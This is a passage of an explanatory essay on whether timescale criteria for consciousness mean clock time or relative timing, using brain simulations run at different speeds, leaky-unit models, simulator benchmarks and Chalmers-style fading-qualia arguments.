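# Do timescale criteria for consciousness mean clock time or relative timing?

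## What timescale criteria require and what changes when a simulation changes speed

Some theories and measures of consciousness include conditions about time, called timescale criteria. For example, a system may have to combine information over two or three seconds, show activity that fades at a certain rate, or keep its rhythms in step with the sights and sounds that reach it. Scientists developed these criteria by studying living brains, whose speed can't be set at will, so they seldom had to specify whether they meant clock time or relative timing.

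A computer simulation of a brain can run at any speed the hardware allows, so it matters whether a timescale criterion refers to clock time or relative timing. Suppose that a brain combines what it hears over a window of two seconds, and that a complete simulation of that brain runs ten times too fast. The window still spans two seconds of simulated activity, but it takes only 0.2 seconds of clock time. If a theory requires integration over "seconds", the simulation meets the requirement in simulated time but not in clock time, even though its internal organisation matches the brain's in every respect.

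### Consciousness, simulation and two kinds of time

Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself. A system has it if there is "something it is like" to be that system, a phrase from the philosopher Thomas Nagel that Kent and Wittmann (2021) use in *Time consciousness*, their survey of how neuroscientific theories handle time. They distinguish changes in neural activity over time, the timing of perception and behaviour, and the experience of time passing. Someone who badly misjudges the length of a film was still conscious during it. The felt duration of an experience, or how long it feels at the time, can also differ from how long it lasts by the clock. Timescale criteria concern whether there is any experience at all.

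The word "simulation" has a loose and a strict use. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) use it for a model that matches a system's outputs, and reserve "emulation" for one that also reproduces the system's internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of biophysical detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary, which may write like the diarist but has none of the causal structure of the diarist's brain. Puzzles about speed require the strict sense, because a system that lacks the brain's internal processes cannot run them faster. In the sense that matters for consciousness, a simulation is therefore a running system, digital or analogue, that reproduces a brain's internal causal dynamics in some detail.

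Clock time is the time in seconds on an ordinary clock beside the system. Model time is the time that passes inside the simulation. When the program computes how the neurons' state would change over one second, one model second passes, however long the computation takes. The speed factor, s, is the number of model seconds simulated per clock second. The simulation runs in real time at s = 1, ten times faster at s = 10, and ten times slower at s = 0.1. A process that takes d model seconds takes d/s clock seconds, and a rhythm of f cycles per model second has a frequency of s × f cycles per clock second.

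Engineers usually quote the inverse of the speed factor, called the real-time factor. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025) define it as clock time divided by model time in *Constructive community race*, a review of efforts to simulate one small patch of cortex. A real-time factor of 0.05 is therefore a speed factor of 20.

Speed is also distinct from temporal resolution. Digital simulators update the neurons in small steps, commonly 0.1 milliseconds of model time. At that step size, a model second takes 10,000 steps, whether the machine runs them in a twentieth of a second or in two minutes.

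A uniform rescaling changes the speed of every process in a system by the same factor, so the ratios between those speeds stay the same. Doubling the speed of the simulated synapses but not of conduction in the simulated nerve fibres would not be a uniform rescaling.

### The main timescale criteria

The intrinsic neural timescale of a brain region is how long its ongoing activity stays correlated with itself. If a signal is high now, it will probably still be fairly high a moment later, but its level is harder to predict after a longer interval. The usual measure of this timescale is the autocorrelation window. To find it, a researcher correlates a recording with a copy of itself shifted by some lag, then lengthens the lag until the correlation falls to a set level. *The brain and its time* (Golesorkhi, Gomez-Pilar and colleagues, 2021) gives half the maximum as a common level in recordings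 of the brain's electrical and magnetic fields. Other studies use 1/e, about 37 percent, or measure the area under the autocorrelation curve instead. Windows are shorter in sensory regions than in regions further from the senses, such as the prefrontal cortex.

Evidence from altered states links the window to consciousness. In the electrical recordings that Golesorkhi and colleagues review, the window lengthened in non-dreaming sleep and under the anaesthetic sevoflurane. It was also abnormally long in patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, who open their eyes but show no sign of awareness. Patients with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, had windows of normal length. This suggests that the lengthening accompanies lost awareness or lost processing of input, not just the inability to move. A measure based on the window's length might require a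 conscious brain's window to fall within some range.

The measured range, though, depends heavily on the instrument. Zeraati, Levina and colleagues (2024), in *Neural timescales from a computational perspective*, report timescales of tens to hundreds of milliseconds for the firing of neurons, about ten times shorter for the electric fields that electrodes pick up in or on the brain, and several seconds for functional magnetic resonance imaging. Some of this spread is a measurement artefact, because functional magnetic resonance imaging tracks blood flow, which responds slowly. Timescales also change with what the person is doing. Golesorkhi and colleagues describe a task with stories and arithmetic that markedly shortened them in higher-order regions. A criterion stated in seconds is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies a recording method and a behavioural state.

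A temporal integration window is the time within which a brain combines separate inputs into one percept or meaning. Kent and Wittmann distinguish two ranges. "Functional moments" of roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds are the units in which the brain handles stimuli, and in their view these are not yet conscious. An "experienced moment" of up to two or three seconds is what a person has in mind at once, as when someone hears the words "Hey Jude" in order but as a single phrase. The evidence for the longer range is mostly behavioural. For example, people group beats into units of a few seconds, and they easily move in time with a regular beat if the intervals are under about three seconds. Kent and Wittmann acknowledge that several mechanisms may produce these results, and some researchers deny that experience has a present of fixed length.

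According to Kent and Wittmann, most prominent theories of consciousness address the shorter range. These include recurrent processing theory, which ties consciousness to feedback within sensory regions, and integrated information theory, which derives a system's timescale from its causal grain, the size and duration of units at which the system has the most causal power over itself. The exception is the temporo-spatial theory of consciousness, which involves integration over seconds to minutes. Depending on the theory, then, the integration window of a conscious brain may be a fifth of a second or two seconds, a difference as large as a tenfold change in a simulation's speed would make.

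The temporo-spatial theory holds that consciousness requires temporal alignment, meaning that the brain's rhythms and timescales match those of its input. The standard example is speech. According to Kent and Wittmann, the brain divides continuous speech into units at a rate of 3 to 6 per second, close to the rate at which people produce syllables. Golesorkhi and colleagues describe findings in which the early auditory cortex, which has fast dynamics, responded to single sounds and words, while regions with slower dynamics responded to whole sentences. They also point out that brain rhythms have much the same frequencies in mammals from mice to humans, whatever the size of the brain, and suggest that a shared environment with shared timescales may be the reason. If they are right, the durations in these criteria partly reflect the timescales of the environment, rather than just the properties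 of human tissue.

### One leaky unit at two speeds

A single leaky unit, the smallest model that has a timescale at all, is enough to show how these quantities respond to a change of speed. Its activity x obeys the equation

τ dx/dt = −x + input

where t is model time and τ (tau), the time constant, sets how quickly x drains away. When the input stops, x falls to about 37 percent of its value in a time τ. Simple models of neurons use this equation for the voltage across the cell membrane. Zeraati and colleagues give 5 to 50 milliseconds as the typical τ for a membrane. Slow synapses, adaptation and feedback through the network can all stretch the timescale of the resulting activity well beyond that. One second is a convenient value for τ, and it lies in the range that brain imaging yields.

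If the input is white noise, the autocorrelation of x at a given lag is exp(−lag/τ). It falls to one half at a lag of τ × ln 2, which is 0.69 seconds when τ = 1 second.

Now let the simulation run at speed factor s. Clock time, u, equals t/s, so x changes s times as much in a clock second as in a model second. Writing the equation in clock time gives

(τ/s) dx/du = −x + input

which is the original equation with τ/s in place of τ. By the clock, the autocorrelation is now exp(−s × lag/τ). At s = 10 it reaches one half after 69 milliseconds. A measurement taken in model time still gives 0.69 seconds.

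Suppose the same brain also has a rhythm of 10 cycles per second (10 hertz), like the alpha rhythm of a person resting with closed eyes. The 0.69-second window in the original brain holds 6.9 cycles of this rhythm. In the simulation at s = 10, the rhythm has a clock frequency of 100 hertz and the window lasts 69 milliseconds, so the window still holds 6.9 cycles.

The noise needs rescaling too. Random kicks add variance to x at a steady rate, D per second. The leak removes variance, and the two balance when the variance of x is Dτ/2. An engineer who shortens τ to 0.1 clock seconds can easily forget to change D per clock second. The autocorrelation window is then 69 milliseconds, as intended, but the variance of x drops to a tenth and the typical size of its fluctuations to about a third. A neuron whose fluctuations used to carry it over its firing threshold may now stay silent, so the system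 is no longer a faster copy of the original.

Multiplying D by s as well corrects this. When s is 10, the noise then adds ten times as much variance per clock second, which amounts to the same sequence of random kicks in a tenth of the time. A digital simulator does this automatically because it draws its random numbers once per step of model time. An analogue device may not, because the electrical noise in its circuits runs on clock time and does not increase when an engineer speeds up the simulated neurons.

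The same is true of a network as of a single unit if transmission delays, synaptic time constants and the rest periods after each spike all shrink by the same factor. Every equation then keeps its form, so the fast network passes through the same states in the same order as the slow one and differs only in its speed as measured by an external clock.

### Which criteria change and which do not

The criteria can be sorted by their units. If a quantity's units include seconds, its value measured by the clock changes with the speed factor. As the speed factor rises, durations shrink, while frequencies, firing rates and bits per second increase. A quantity in which the seconds cancel does not change. The table shows the example brain, with its two-second integration window, at three speeds.

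| Measured by the clock | s = 0.1 | s = 1 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation window (τ = 1 model second) | 6.9 s | 0.69 s | 69 ms |
| Temporal integration window | 20 s | 2 s | 0.2 s |
| Frequency of the rhythm | 1 Hz | 10 Hz | 100 Hz |
| Cycles of the rhythm per autocorrelation window | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Integration window divided by autocorrelation window | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Lag of a spike behind the peak of the rhythm | quarter cycle | quarter cycle | quarter cycle |
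| Syllables of live speech per integration window | 100 | 10 | 1 |

Phase relations stay the same when a simulation changes speed because they are fractions of a cycle. A neuron that fires 25 milliseconds after the peak of a 10-hertz rhythm fires a quarter of a cycle after the peak. At s = 10, the rhythm runs at 100 hertz and the neuron fires 2.5 milliseconds after the peak, which is still a quarter of a cycle.

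Power-law exponents also stay the same when a simulation changes speed, but their measured values can change. Over a wide range of frequencies, the power of brain signals falls off roughly as 1/f^β, where f is frequency and β is the exponent. Speeding up the system shifts the whole spectrum towards higher frequencies without altering its slope. But researchers fit the slope over a fixed band in hertz, which does not shift with the spectrum, so a criterion based on the exponent can depend on clock time through the method of measurement. The leaky unit, for example, has an exponential autocorrelation. As Zeraati and colleagues explain, this corresponds to a spectrum that is flat up to a bend at 1/(2πτ) and then falls off as 1/f². For τ = 1 second the bend is at 0.16 hertz, so a fit between 1 and 70 hertz, the usual range of electrical and magnetic recordings, covers only the steep part. At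 s = 100 the bend is at 16 hertz, inside the band, and the fitted slope is shallower although no ratio within the system has changed.

The choice between clock time and relative timing matters for the autocorrelation window. Sevoflurane lengthens this window, and running a simulation of an alert person slowly also lengthens it in clock time. On a clock-time reading, the criterion would therefore group that simulation at s = 0.1 with anaesthetised people. An engineer could also bring the simulation of an anaesthetised brain back into the waking range by speeding it up. This is awkward for the clock-time reading but doesn't refute it. A criterion can be necessary without being sufficient, so the sped-up anaesthetised brain might still fail on other grounds, such as its balance of slow and fast activity.

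A ratio can change with a simulation's speed if one of its terms lies outside the simulation. If someone talks to the example brain through a microphone at five syllables a second, the number of syllables per two-second window is 10/s: ten at s = 1, one at s = 10, and a hundred at s = 0.1.

In model time, the fast simulation receives half a syllable per second. A syllable that takes 200 milliseconds in the room lasts two model seconds, and a voice with a pitch of 200 hertz arrives at 20 hertz, near the lower limit of human hearing. The slow simulation receives fifty syllables per model second, each lasting 20 milliseconds, so a single functional moment of 100 to 300 milliseconds contains five to fifteen of them. Both rates fall outside the range of 3 to 6 units per second in which a brain segments speech. Neither simulation could follow the speech, for reasons unrelated to the simulation's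 internal proportions.

Playing the fast simulation a recording sped up ten times corrects the misalignment, because the simulation's window then holds ten syllables again. Similarly, a simulated brain would never be misaligned with a simulated world that runs at the same speed factor. Misalignment therefore depends on the speed of a system relative to its surroundings.

### How fast real brain simulators run

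Existing simulators run at a very wide range of speeds. Their shared benchmark is a model of the neurons and synapses beneath one square millimetre of cortex, about 77,000 neurons with 300 million synapses, which Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published in 2014. According to Senk and colleagues, computers at first needed several minutes to simulate one second of its activity. SpiNNaker, a machine from the University of Manchester, links many small low-power processors. Its builders designed it to run in real time, but in 2018 it ran this model at only s = 0.05. Distributing the work better brought it to s = 1 the following year. By 2023 neuroAIx, a cluster of reconfigurable chips, had reached s = 20.

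Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) set the current record of 22.7 times real time in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*. They used four commercial Graphcore processors, which keep memory beside each computing core, and simulated fifteen minutes of cortical activity in about 40 seconds. Moving data limits the speed far more than arithmetic does, and with eight processors the best speed they reached was only 15.6 times real time. Modellers would like to reach 100 times real time, chiefly to study learning, which takes a brain hours or days.

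Analogue chips run much faster but model smaller networks. On BrainScaleS-2, developed at Heidelberg University, each neuron is an electrical circuit that obeys the neuron's equations in continuous time, instead of a program that calculates them. The circuit's time constant is the ratio of a capacitance to a conductance, so suitable components make it run quickly. *Amortized Inference of Neuron Parameters on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) describes a chip with 512 such circuits and an adjustable speed, set in that work to s = 1,000. At that speed, a two-second integration window would last two milliseconds, and a syllable spoken at normal speed would take up more than three minutes of model time. Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the square millimetre of cortex would need over 2,000 of these chips, while the two rack cabinets described in *Sustainable operation of research infrastructure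 for novel computing* (2025) hold at most 32.

A fast system can still deal with the outside world if the task suits its pace. In *Real-time processing of analog signals on accelerated neuromorphic hardware* (2026), researchers fed live sound directly into a BrainScaleS-2 chip, which located the source by comparing the signals for two ears. Sound reaches one ear a fraction of a millisecond before the other. At s = 1,000, a gap of half a millisecond lasts half a model second, so the speed that would ruin speech comprehension helps here by giving the circuits ample time to register the gap.

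Simulations that approach the size of whole brains are slow. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) ran a model of 32 visual areas of the macaque, with 4.13 million neurons, about 15 times slower than real time (*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*). In November 2025 GeekWire reported that the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japanese partners had simulated the entire mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The model had nearly ten million neurons, each made up of hundreds of interacting compartments, and took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller.

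Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Twin Brain*, simulated a human-scale network of 86 billion simplified neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. Each model second took between one and two minutes of clock time. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, have since simulated the same number of neurons with 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. They measure performance by arithmetic operations per second (24.44 quadrillion) and by how well the program spreads over 18,432 computing nodes.

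| System | Neurons | Clock seconds per model second | Speed factor | A two-second window lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS-2 chip | 512 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 2 ms |
| Graphcore processors (Schöfmann and colleagues) | 77,000 | 0.044 | 22.7 | 88 ms |
| SpiNNaker, since 2019 | 77,000 | 1 | 1 | 2 s |
| Macaque visual areas (Golosio and colleagues) | 4.13 million | 15 | 0.067 | 30 s |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | nearly 10 million | up to 32 | 0.031 or more | up to 64 s |
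| Human-scale model (Lu and colleagues) | 86 billion | 65 to 118.8 | 0.015 to 0.008 | 2 to 4 minutes |

The speed factor falls more than a hundred-thousandfold from top to bottom. Size is the main reason, but wiring also matters. Lu and colleagues list a model of a cat's cerebellum, a part of the brain with a very regular structure, that simulated a billion neurons in real time in 2019.

None of these systems is a faithful copy of a brain. The human-scale model of Feng and colleagues, for example, cannot learn because its synapses never change. Zanichelli and colleagues find that simulating a mammalian brain in real time strains computing power, memory and the connections between processors, even with simplified neurons. The first detailed simulation of a human brain may well run slowly, so how we judge slow simulations will probably matter in practice before how we judge fast ones.

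Large digital simulations also don't run at a single speed factor. The model of Lu and colleagues took 65 clock seconds per model second when its neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, and 118.8 when they fired about 30 times, because every spike is a message the machine has to deliver. If a simulated brain's activity rises and falls within a run, a busy stretch will presumably take longer by the clock than a quiet stretch of equal model duration. Model time would then be stretched unevenly, so an autocorrelation window measured by the clock would be distorted as well as lengthened.

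Events inside the machine can occur in a different order from events in the model. CerebroSim sends some spikes across its network early, to make use of idle moments, and holds each one until the step of model time at which it should affect the receiving neuron. The simulated neurons therefore get every spike on schedule, although the electronic signals that carry the spikes follow a different schedule. Whether that difference matters depends on whether consciousness accompanies the simulated process or the physical process that implements it.

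A criterion stated in "seconds" can be read in three ways. On the relative-timing view, only the order and relative durations of a system's internal processes matter for consciousness, so the simulation that runs its two-second window in 0.2 seconds meets the criterion as well as the original brain does. On the world-coupling view, a conscious system's timing must match that of an environment it interacts with, so the same simulation fails with a live speaker but may pass in a simulated room that runs at the simulation's speed. On the physical-duration view, the real duration or continuous physical flow of the underlying process matters in itself, so 0.2 seconds may be too short regardless of the system's relative timing or environment.

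## The view that only relative timing matters

The relative-timing view comes from functionalism, which holds that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, not on what they are made of. Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, traces the idea partly to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who noticed that one program can run on computers with quite different mechanisms. A program can also run at different speeds. Uniformly speeding up or slowing down a simulated brain preserves its causes and effects, their order and their relative durations. If experience depends on that pattern alone, the brain has the same experiences at s = 10 as at s = 1.

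### Organizational invariance and speed

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, David Chalmers (1995) argues that any system with the same fine-grained functional organization as a conscious system has qualitatively identical experiences. He calls this the principle of organizational invariance. "Fine-grained" means detailed enough to determine how the system would behave in any circumstances, and he expects that describing the brain at the level of neurons is detailed enough. To specify an organization, one lists the components, the possible states of each, and the rules by which each component's state depends on inputs and on the previous states of all the components. He also makes this case in his book *The Conscious Mind* (1996).

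This definition contains no rates. The word "previous" specifies order but not duration. Chalmers's conditions for running a computation, in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012), also specify order but not duration. A system in a given state, with a given input, must reliably move to the right next state, however long that takes. He also lists changes that preserve a system's "causal topology", his term for its abstract pattern of interaction, including moving the system, stretching it, and replacing a mechanical link with an electrical one. The list doesn't mention speed, but it ends with any other change that preserves the pattern of interaction, and speeding up or slowing down the whole system uniformly seems to qualify. In the 1995 paper, Chalmers also mentions an "isomorph" (a system with the same organization) that is much faster or slower than the original,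 so he evidently doesn't count speed as part of a system's organization.

He requires isomorphs to be in corresponding states "at the time in question" because a sleeping twin doesn't share his experiences. Taken literally, this would disqualify a simulation at s = 10, which is nine model seconds ahead of the original brain after one clock second. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) words the condition as corresponding states "at corresponding times". A fast simulation can meet this condition, since its state after 0.1 clock seconds corresponds to the brain's state after one.

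In a digital description of a system, the relative durations of its processes appear as numbers of steps. If each step represents 0.1 milliseconds of model time, a two-second integration window takes 20,000 steps and one cycle of a 10-hertz rhythm takes 1,000, so the window holds twenty cycles however fast the computer runs. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that models of digital computation leave out the clock duration of a step. Chalmers also accepts descriptions that use differential equations. These do contain rates, so changing a time constant from 0.1 seconds to one second gives a different equation. A functionalist who uses them has to add that the unit of time is arbitrary.

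The most recent formal version of the view leaves this assumption unstated. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, count two systems as having the same organization if their states, inputs, possible interventions and possible measurements match one to one, and if matching interventions have matching effects. They don't require times to match. They work out the mathematics only for systems that change in discrete steps, where "time" can be the step number. In continuous time, the activity of a fast copy would match the original's only after someone stretched its time axis. Proponents of the physical-duration view dispute that this stretching is harmless, so the definition can't settle the matter by itself.

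In an earlier paper, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), the same two researchers criticise cruder forms of functionalism for neglecting temporal and dynamical properties. They suggest that consciousness may depend on a process that continually acts on itself. Speeding up or slowing down every part of a process by the same factor preserves every such loop, so a theorist can accept their criticism and still hold that absolute speed is irrelevant.

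### Raising the speed in small steps

A thought experiment in which the speed changes gradually gives a reason to believe that only relative timing matters.

The online essay *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* describes a closed simulation, which receives no input from outside. Its author remarks that running it slower than real time makes no difference from the simulated mind's perspective, because its surroundings slow down as well. An operator could run a similar simulation of a person in a house, starting at s = 1 and raising the speed by 1 percent after every model minute. When the speed passes s = 10, at the 232nd increase, the person has lived through almost four hours, while about an hour and a half has passed in the laboratory.

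1. The person is conscious at s = 1.
2. The changes of speed don't alter the sequence of states. Given the same random numbers, the program computes the same neural activity, memories, words and movements for each model second as it would have at a constant speed.
3. Suppose that the person is not conscious at s = 10. Experience must then either stop between two neighbouring speeds or fade over a range of speeds.
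4. If it stops, a 1 percent increase takes the person from full experience to none, with no effect on anything the person thinks or does.
5. If it fades, there are speeds at which the person has only faint experience but judges it to be vivid.
6. Both outcomes are implausible, so the person is probably still conscious at s = 10.

The person couldn't detect a threshold, because noticing a change would be an event in the simulated brain, and the sequence of states contains no such event. If the operator later returned to s = 1, the person would remember the whole afternoon in detail, including any hours in which, on the threshold hypothesis, they had no experience.

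The argument requires that only the speed changes. Shiller warns that a computer might implement the right organization in the wrong way, and in practice speeding up a computation often involves using different processors or dividing the work among them differently. The cleanest version of the argument therefore uses a single machine that executes the same steps faster.

### Which premises of the fading-qualia argument carry over

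The argument is modelled on Chalmers's fading-qualia argument ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience), in which silicon chips replace a person's neurons one by one. Each chip does the same job as the neuron it replaces. If the final all-silicon system has no experience, then experience must either fade gradually or vanish suddenly along the way. In the gradual case, Joe, who is partway through the replacement, watches a basketball game and describes the uniforms as bright red and yellow while experiencing only tepid pink and murky brown. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational being whose mind works normally could be so wrong about its own experience. He also rejects a sudden loss of experience when one neuron is replaced, since it would require a discontinuity unlike any in the known fundamental laws.

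The premise that organization stays the same is more secure when a simulation changes speed than when silicon chips replace neurons. A chip has to reproduce everything a neuron does that matters to the network, and some philosophers doubt that anything but living tissue could, whereas a change of speed involves no new parts. But the speed argument only connects one simulation with another, so it can't show that a simulation at s = 1 is conscious. Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, would reject the assumption that it is, because he holds that computation can simulate the causal structure of cognition but not implement it.

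John Searle's reply to neuron replacement works no better against a change of speed. He imagined a patient who inwardly realises that he is going blind while his voice, out of his control, reports a red object. Chalmers answers that the new beliefs would have nowhere to exist, since the system functions just as it did before. Likewise, if the simulated person panicked as the world went dark, that panic would have to be somewhere in the simulation's sequence of states, which doesn't contain it.

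The premise about accurate self-knowledge also applies here, but it only counts against experience fading. Someone whose experience has stopped altogether is no longer a conscious being who could be mistaken about it. Mogensen points out that ordinary experience may itself consist of discrete frames with gaps between them, and that we wouldn't notice the gaps because no one would be "there" to register them. An unnoticed threshold is therefore not absurd in itself, so the argument against it has to rest on discontinuity and arbitrariness.

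It is harder to show that a threshold would be arbitrary for speed than for silicon. There is no obvious reason why experience should vanish when a brain is 50 percent silicon but not when it is 25 percent silicon. But a theory may provide a reason for a speed threshold. If integration had to last at least a quarter of a second by the clock, for example, the brain with the two-second window would lose consciousness just above s = 8. The theory would still need evidence, but someone with good grounds for accepting it wouldn't find the threshold arbitrary.

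Mogensen also describes a third option. It may become indeterminate whether Joe has his original vivid experience, while he determinately has no other. Joe would then never be a conscious being with faded colours, and there would be no particular neuron at which his experience determinately stops. In the silicon case, the vagueness comes from the term "brain activity", because it is unclear how much of an active system must be neural for the term to apply. In the speed case, it could come from "seconds", since two seconds clearly qualifies, 0.2 seconds clearly doesn't, and 0.8 is hard to classify.

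This escape is, if anything, easier for changes in speed than for neuron replacement. Surgeons could replace all the neurons for vision first, which might seem to leave Joe determinately blind but otherwise conscious. To avoid that result, Mogensen has to assume that the parts of an experience are conscious only as parts of the whole. Uniform rescaling changes the speed of vision and hearing equally, so an opponent doesn't need that assumption unless different kinds of experience have different minimum durations.

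In another argument, about "dancing qualia", Chalmers imagines a switch that connects either a neural circuit or an equivalent silicon one to the rest of the brain. If the two circuits produced different colour experiences, an apple could look red, then blue, then red again as someone flipped the switch, and the subject would notice nothing. He concedes that this argument doesn't cover speed, because a circuit that runs much too fast can't work with the rest of a normal brain. Speed alone might therefore still invert colour experiences, a possibility he calls "quite arbitrary".

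A closed simulation narrows this gap, because the operator can switch the whole system between s = 1 and s = 10. If colour experience depended on speed, the person's experience of the apple's colour would change with each switch without the person noticing. One remaining difficulty is that a change of speed affects every part of the system at once. Chalmers limits the switched circuit to a small part of the brain, since switching half of it might create a new person, who would have no change to notice. However, a change of speed replaces no parts and erases no memories.

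### Whether identical reports are evidence

The main objection is that the set-up guarantees that the person's reports match at every speed. The program would produce the words "I feel perfectly normal" at s = 10 whether or not anyone felt anything. The report is equally probable on both hypotheses, so it shouldn't change anyone's estimate of which is true. Chalmers says the evidence from his switching experiment would be hard to dispute seriously, but that seems wrong for the same reason, since he accepts that the outcome is known in advance.

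A functionalist can reply that the argument relies on a general principle, that a rational and attentive being can notice a large change in its own experience, and so doesn't need the reports as evidence. Chalmers argues that people already depend on this principle. The molecules in a brain change constantly while its neurons go on doing the same jobs, and people don't worry that the colours they experience are changing too, because they assume they would notice. If speed could alter experience without the subject being able to tell, that assumption would no longer be safe.

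According to Mogensen, the philosopher Ned Block objects to the principle, saying that Joe's introspection is plainly misfiring and that calling him healthy merely because his functional organization is intact begs the question. People with Anton syndrome are also a possible counterexample, since they are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers sets such cases aside because these patients' reasoning is impaired. But the principle rests on experience with ordinary human brains, so applying it to a system at s = 10 is an extrapolation. The gradual-change argument therefore makes it hard to deny that a fast simulation is conscious, but it has much less force against someone with an independent reason to care about clock time.

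### Reading "seconds" as a ratio

On the relative-timing view, a timescale criterion must give the same result at every speed. It can therefore depend only on quantities that stay the same when all the system's processes speed up or slow down by the same factor, such as the ratio of two internal durations. A criterion such as "integration over seconds" would have to measure integration time against another internal duration instead of in clock seconds.

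The functional moment is an obvious candidate for the unit. Kent and Wittmann's experienced moment of two or three seconds is about 7 to 30 times as long as their functional moments of 100 to 300 milliseconds, so the criterion could require a system to combine information over a stretch that many times as long as its basic unit of processing. With functional moments of 200 milliseconds, the brain with the two-second window has a ratio of 10, and so does any copy of it that runs uniformly faster or slower.

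The ratio could use a different denominator, since the same window also spans 20 cycles of the alpha rhythm, 2.9 autocorrelation windows, or 40 to 400 times the time constant of a neuron's membrane. A uniformly rescaled copy matches the original on all of these ratios, but the choice matters a great deal for a machine with a different design, which might have something like functional moments but no alpha rhythm. A theorist who means a ratio therefore has to say which fast process belongs in it, and why.

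The ratio reading can separate an anaesthetised brain from a slow simulation of an alert person, which the clock-time reading groups together. Suppose an anaesthetic doubles the autocorrelation window from 0.69 to 1.4 seconds and leaves the two-second integration window unchanged. The ratio of the integration window to the autocorrelation window then falls from 2.9 to about 1.4, whereas in the slow simulation it stays at 2.9. But the view also makes the risky prediction that a drug that slowed every process in the brain by the same factor could not abolish consciousness by doing so.

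### What the view still excludes

On this view, slowing a system down doesn't make any of its processes slower relative to its basic unit. Suppose a network combines information over a window of 20 milliseconds and has a basic unit of 10 milliseconds. At one-hundredth speed (s = 0.01), the window lasts two seconds, which would satisfy a criterion stated in clock time. But the basic unit now lasts one second, so the ratio is still 2, far below the range of 7 to 30.

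Kanai and Ma describe a more extreme case. They take a small circuit in which two components, x and y, repeatedly update each other, and "unfold" it into a chain with a new pair of components for every step. For inputs up to a fixed length, the chain produces exactly the same outputs as the circuit. But each component in the chain acts only once, so no single component sustains an activity across steps, and there is no slow process to compare with a fast one. An experimenter can distinguish the two systems by intervening, because holding y fixed means fixing one component in the circuit but a whole series of them in the chain.

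The right ratios are not sufficient either. *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* imagines recording every state of a simulated mind and then loading the states back into memory in order, at the original pace. All the proportions stay the same, and the paper tentatively leans toward the view that the replayed mind is conscious. The definition in Chalmers rules this out, because one state in the replay doesn't cause the next. If someone altered a stored state, the following one would load just as before. The relative-timing view therefore requires a pattern of causes with certain proportions, rather than just a sequence with those proportions.

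Unlike uniform rescaling, speeding up some parts of a system more than others changes their relative timing, so on this view consciousness might not survive it. Suppose a neuron's signal takes 25 milliseconds to reach a region with a 10-hertz rhythm. A signal sent at the peak of the rhythm arrives a quarter of a cycle later. If the rhythm doubles in speed but the delay stays the same, each cycle lasts 50 milliseconds and the signal arrives half a cycle later, in the trough. An input that used to arrive when the region was fairly responsive may now have little effect. Halving the delay as well would restore the original relative timing.

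A fast component can work in a slow system if it delays its output. A silicon neuron might finish its calculation in a microsecond and hold the result until a living neuron would have fired. Its neighbours would receive every signal on time, so the organization at the level of neurons would be the same, even though the relative timing of the processes inside the chip would be quite different. The differences in speed that the view allows therefore depend on the level of detail at which organization matters. Chalmers expects the level of neurons to be fine enough.

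Small discrepancies may not matter much. Kanai and Ma show that if two systems' organizations differ by less than ε, their experiences differ by less than L × ε, where the constant L expresses how sensitive experience is to organization. But they assume that L exists, and nobody knows its value. Also, ε may be large, because a modest mismatch in speed can greatly change which events influence which, as the example of the delayed signal shows.

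The uneven pace of large digital simulations is less of a problem, because all the simulated processes slow down together and their relative timing in model time stays the same.

### Internal timing and the need for an environment

Someone can hold that only relative timing matters inside a system and still believe that consciousness requires interaction with an environment. Chalmers makes an exception for mental properties that depend partly on the outside world, such as knowledge, but not for experience. Kanai and Ma allow for a stronger dependence on the outside world. If a theory holds that consciousness involves a body and its surroundings, a copy has to reproduce both as part of the system's organization, along with the timing of the exchange between them.

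Some of the proportions that matter would then be between the system and its environment, such as the number of syllables that arrive in each integration window. The gradual-change argument is compatible with this position, because in its scenario the house speeds up along with the person.

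## The view that timing must match the outside world

The world-coupling view requires a conscious system to keep pace with its surroundings, as the person in the simulated house does. Its main scientific source is the temporo-spatial theory of consciousness, particularly its account of temporal alignment.

### How alignment is supposed to work

Northoff and Huang (2017), in *How do the brain's time and space mediate consciousness*, give separate explanations for the level of consciousness and for its contents. In their view, whether someone is conscious at all depends on how the slow and fast rhythms of the brain's spontaneous activity fit together, while alignment explains why a particular sight, sound or thought becomes conscious. They call alignment a "neural prerequisite" of conscious content, meaning that it is necessary but not sufficient for a stimulus to be experienced.

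Alignment can involve a single stimulus, a sequence or a whole lifetime. For single stimuli, Northoff and Huang cite an experiment in which people received barely perceptible touches on the right index finger, at random intervals of 1.5 to 4.5 seconds. Participants noticed a touch most often when a very slow fluctuation in the brain's electrical activity was rising, and least often when it was falling. The proposed explanation is that the brain's excitability varies over each cycle, so the same touch produces a stronger response at some moments than at others.

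Sequences need longer windows. Huang (2023), in *Temporospatial Nestedness in Consciousness*, gives windows of hundreds of milliseconds for words, a few seconds for sentences and tens of seconds for paragraphs. Northoff and Huang also point to fluctuations of 0.01 hertz, whose cycles last 100 seconds. They suggest that stimuli arriving during the same long excitable stretch are combined into one experience, like the notes of a melody.

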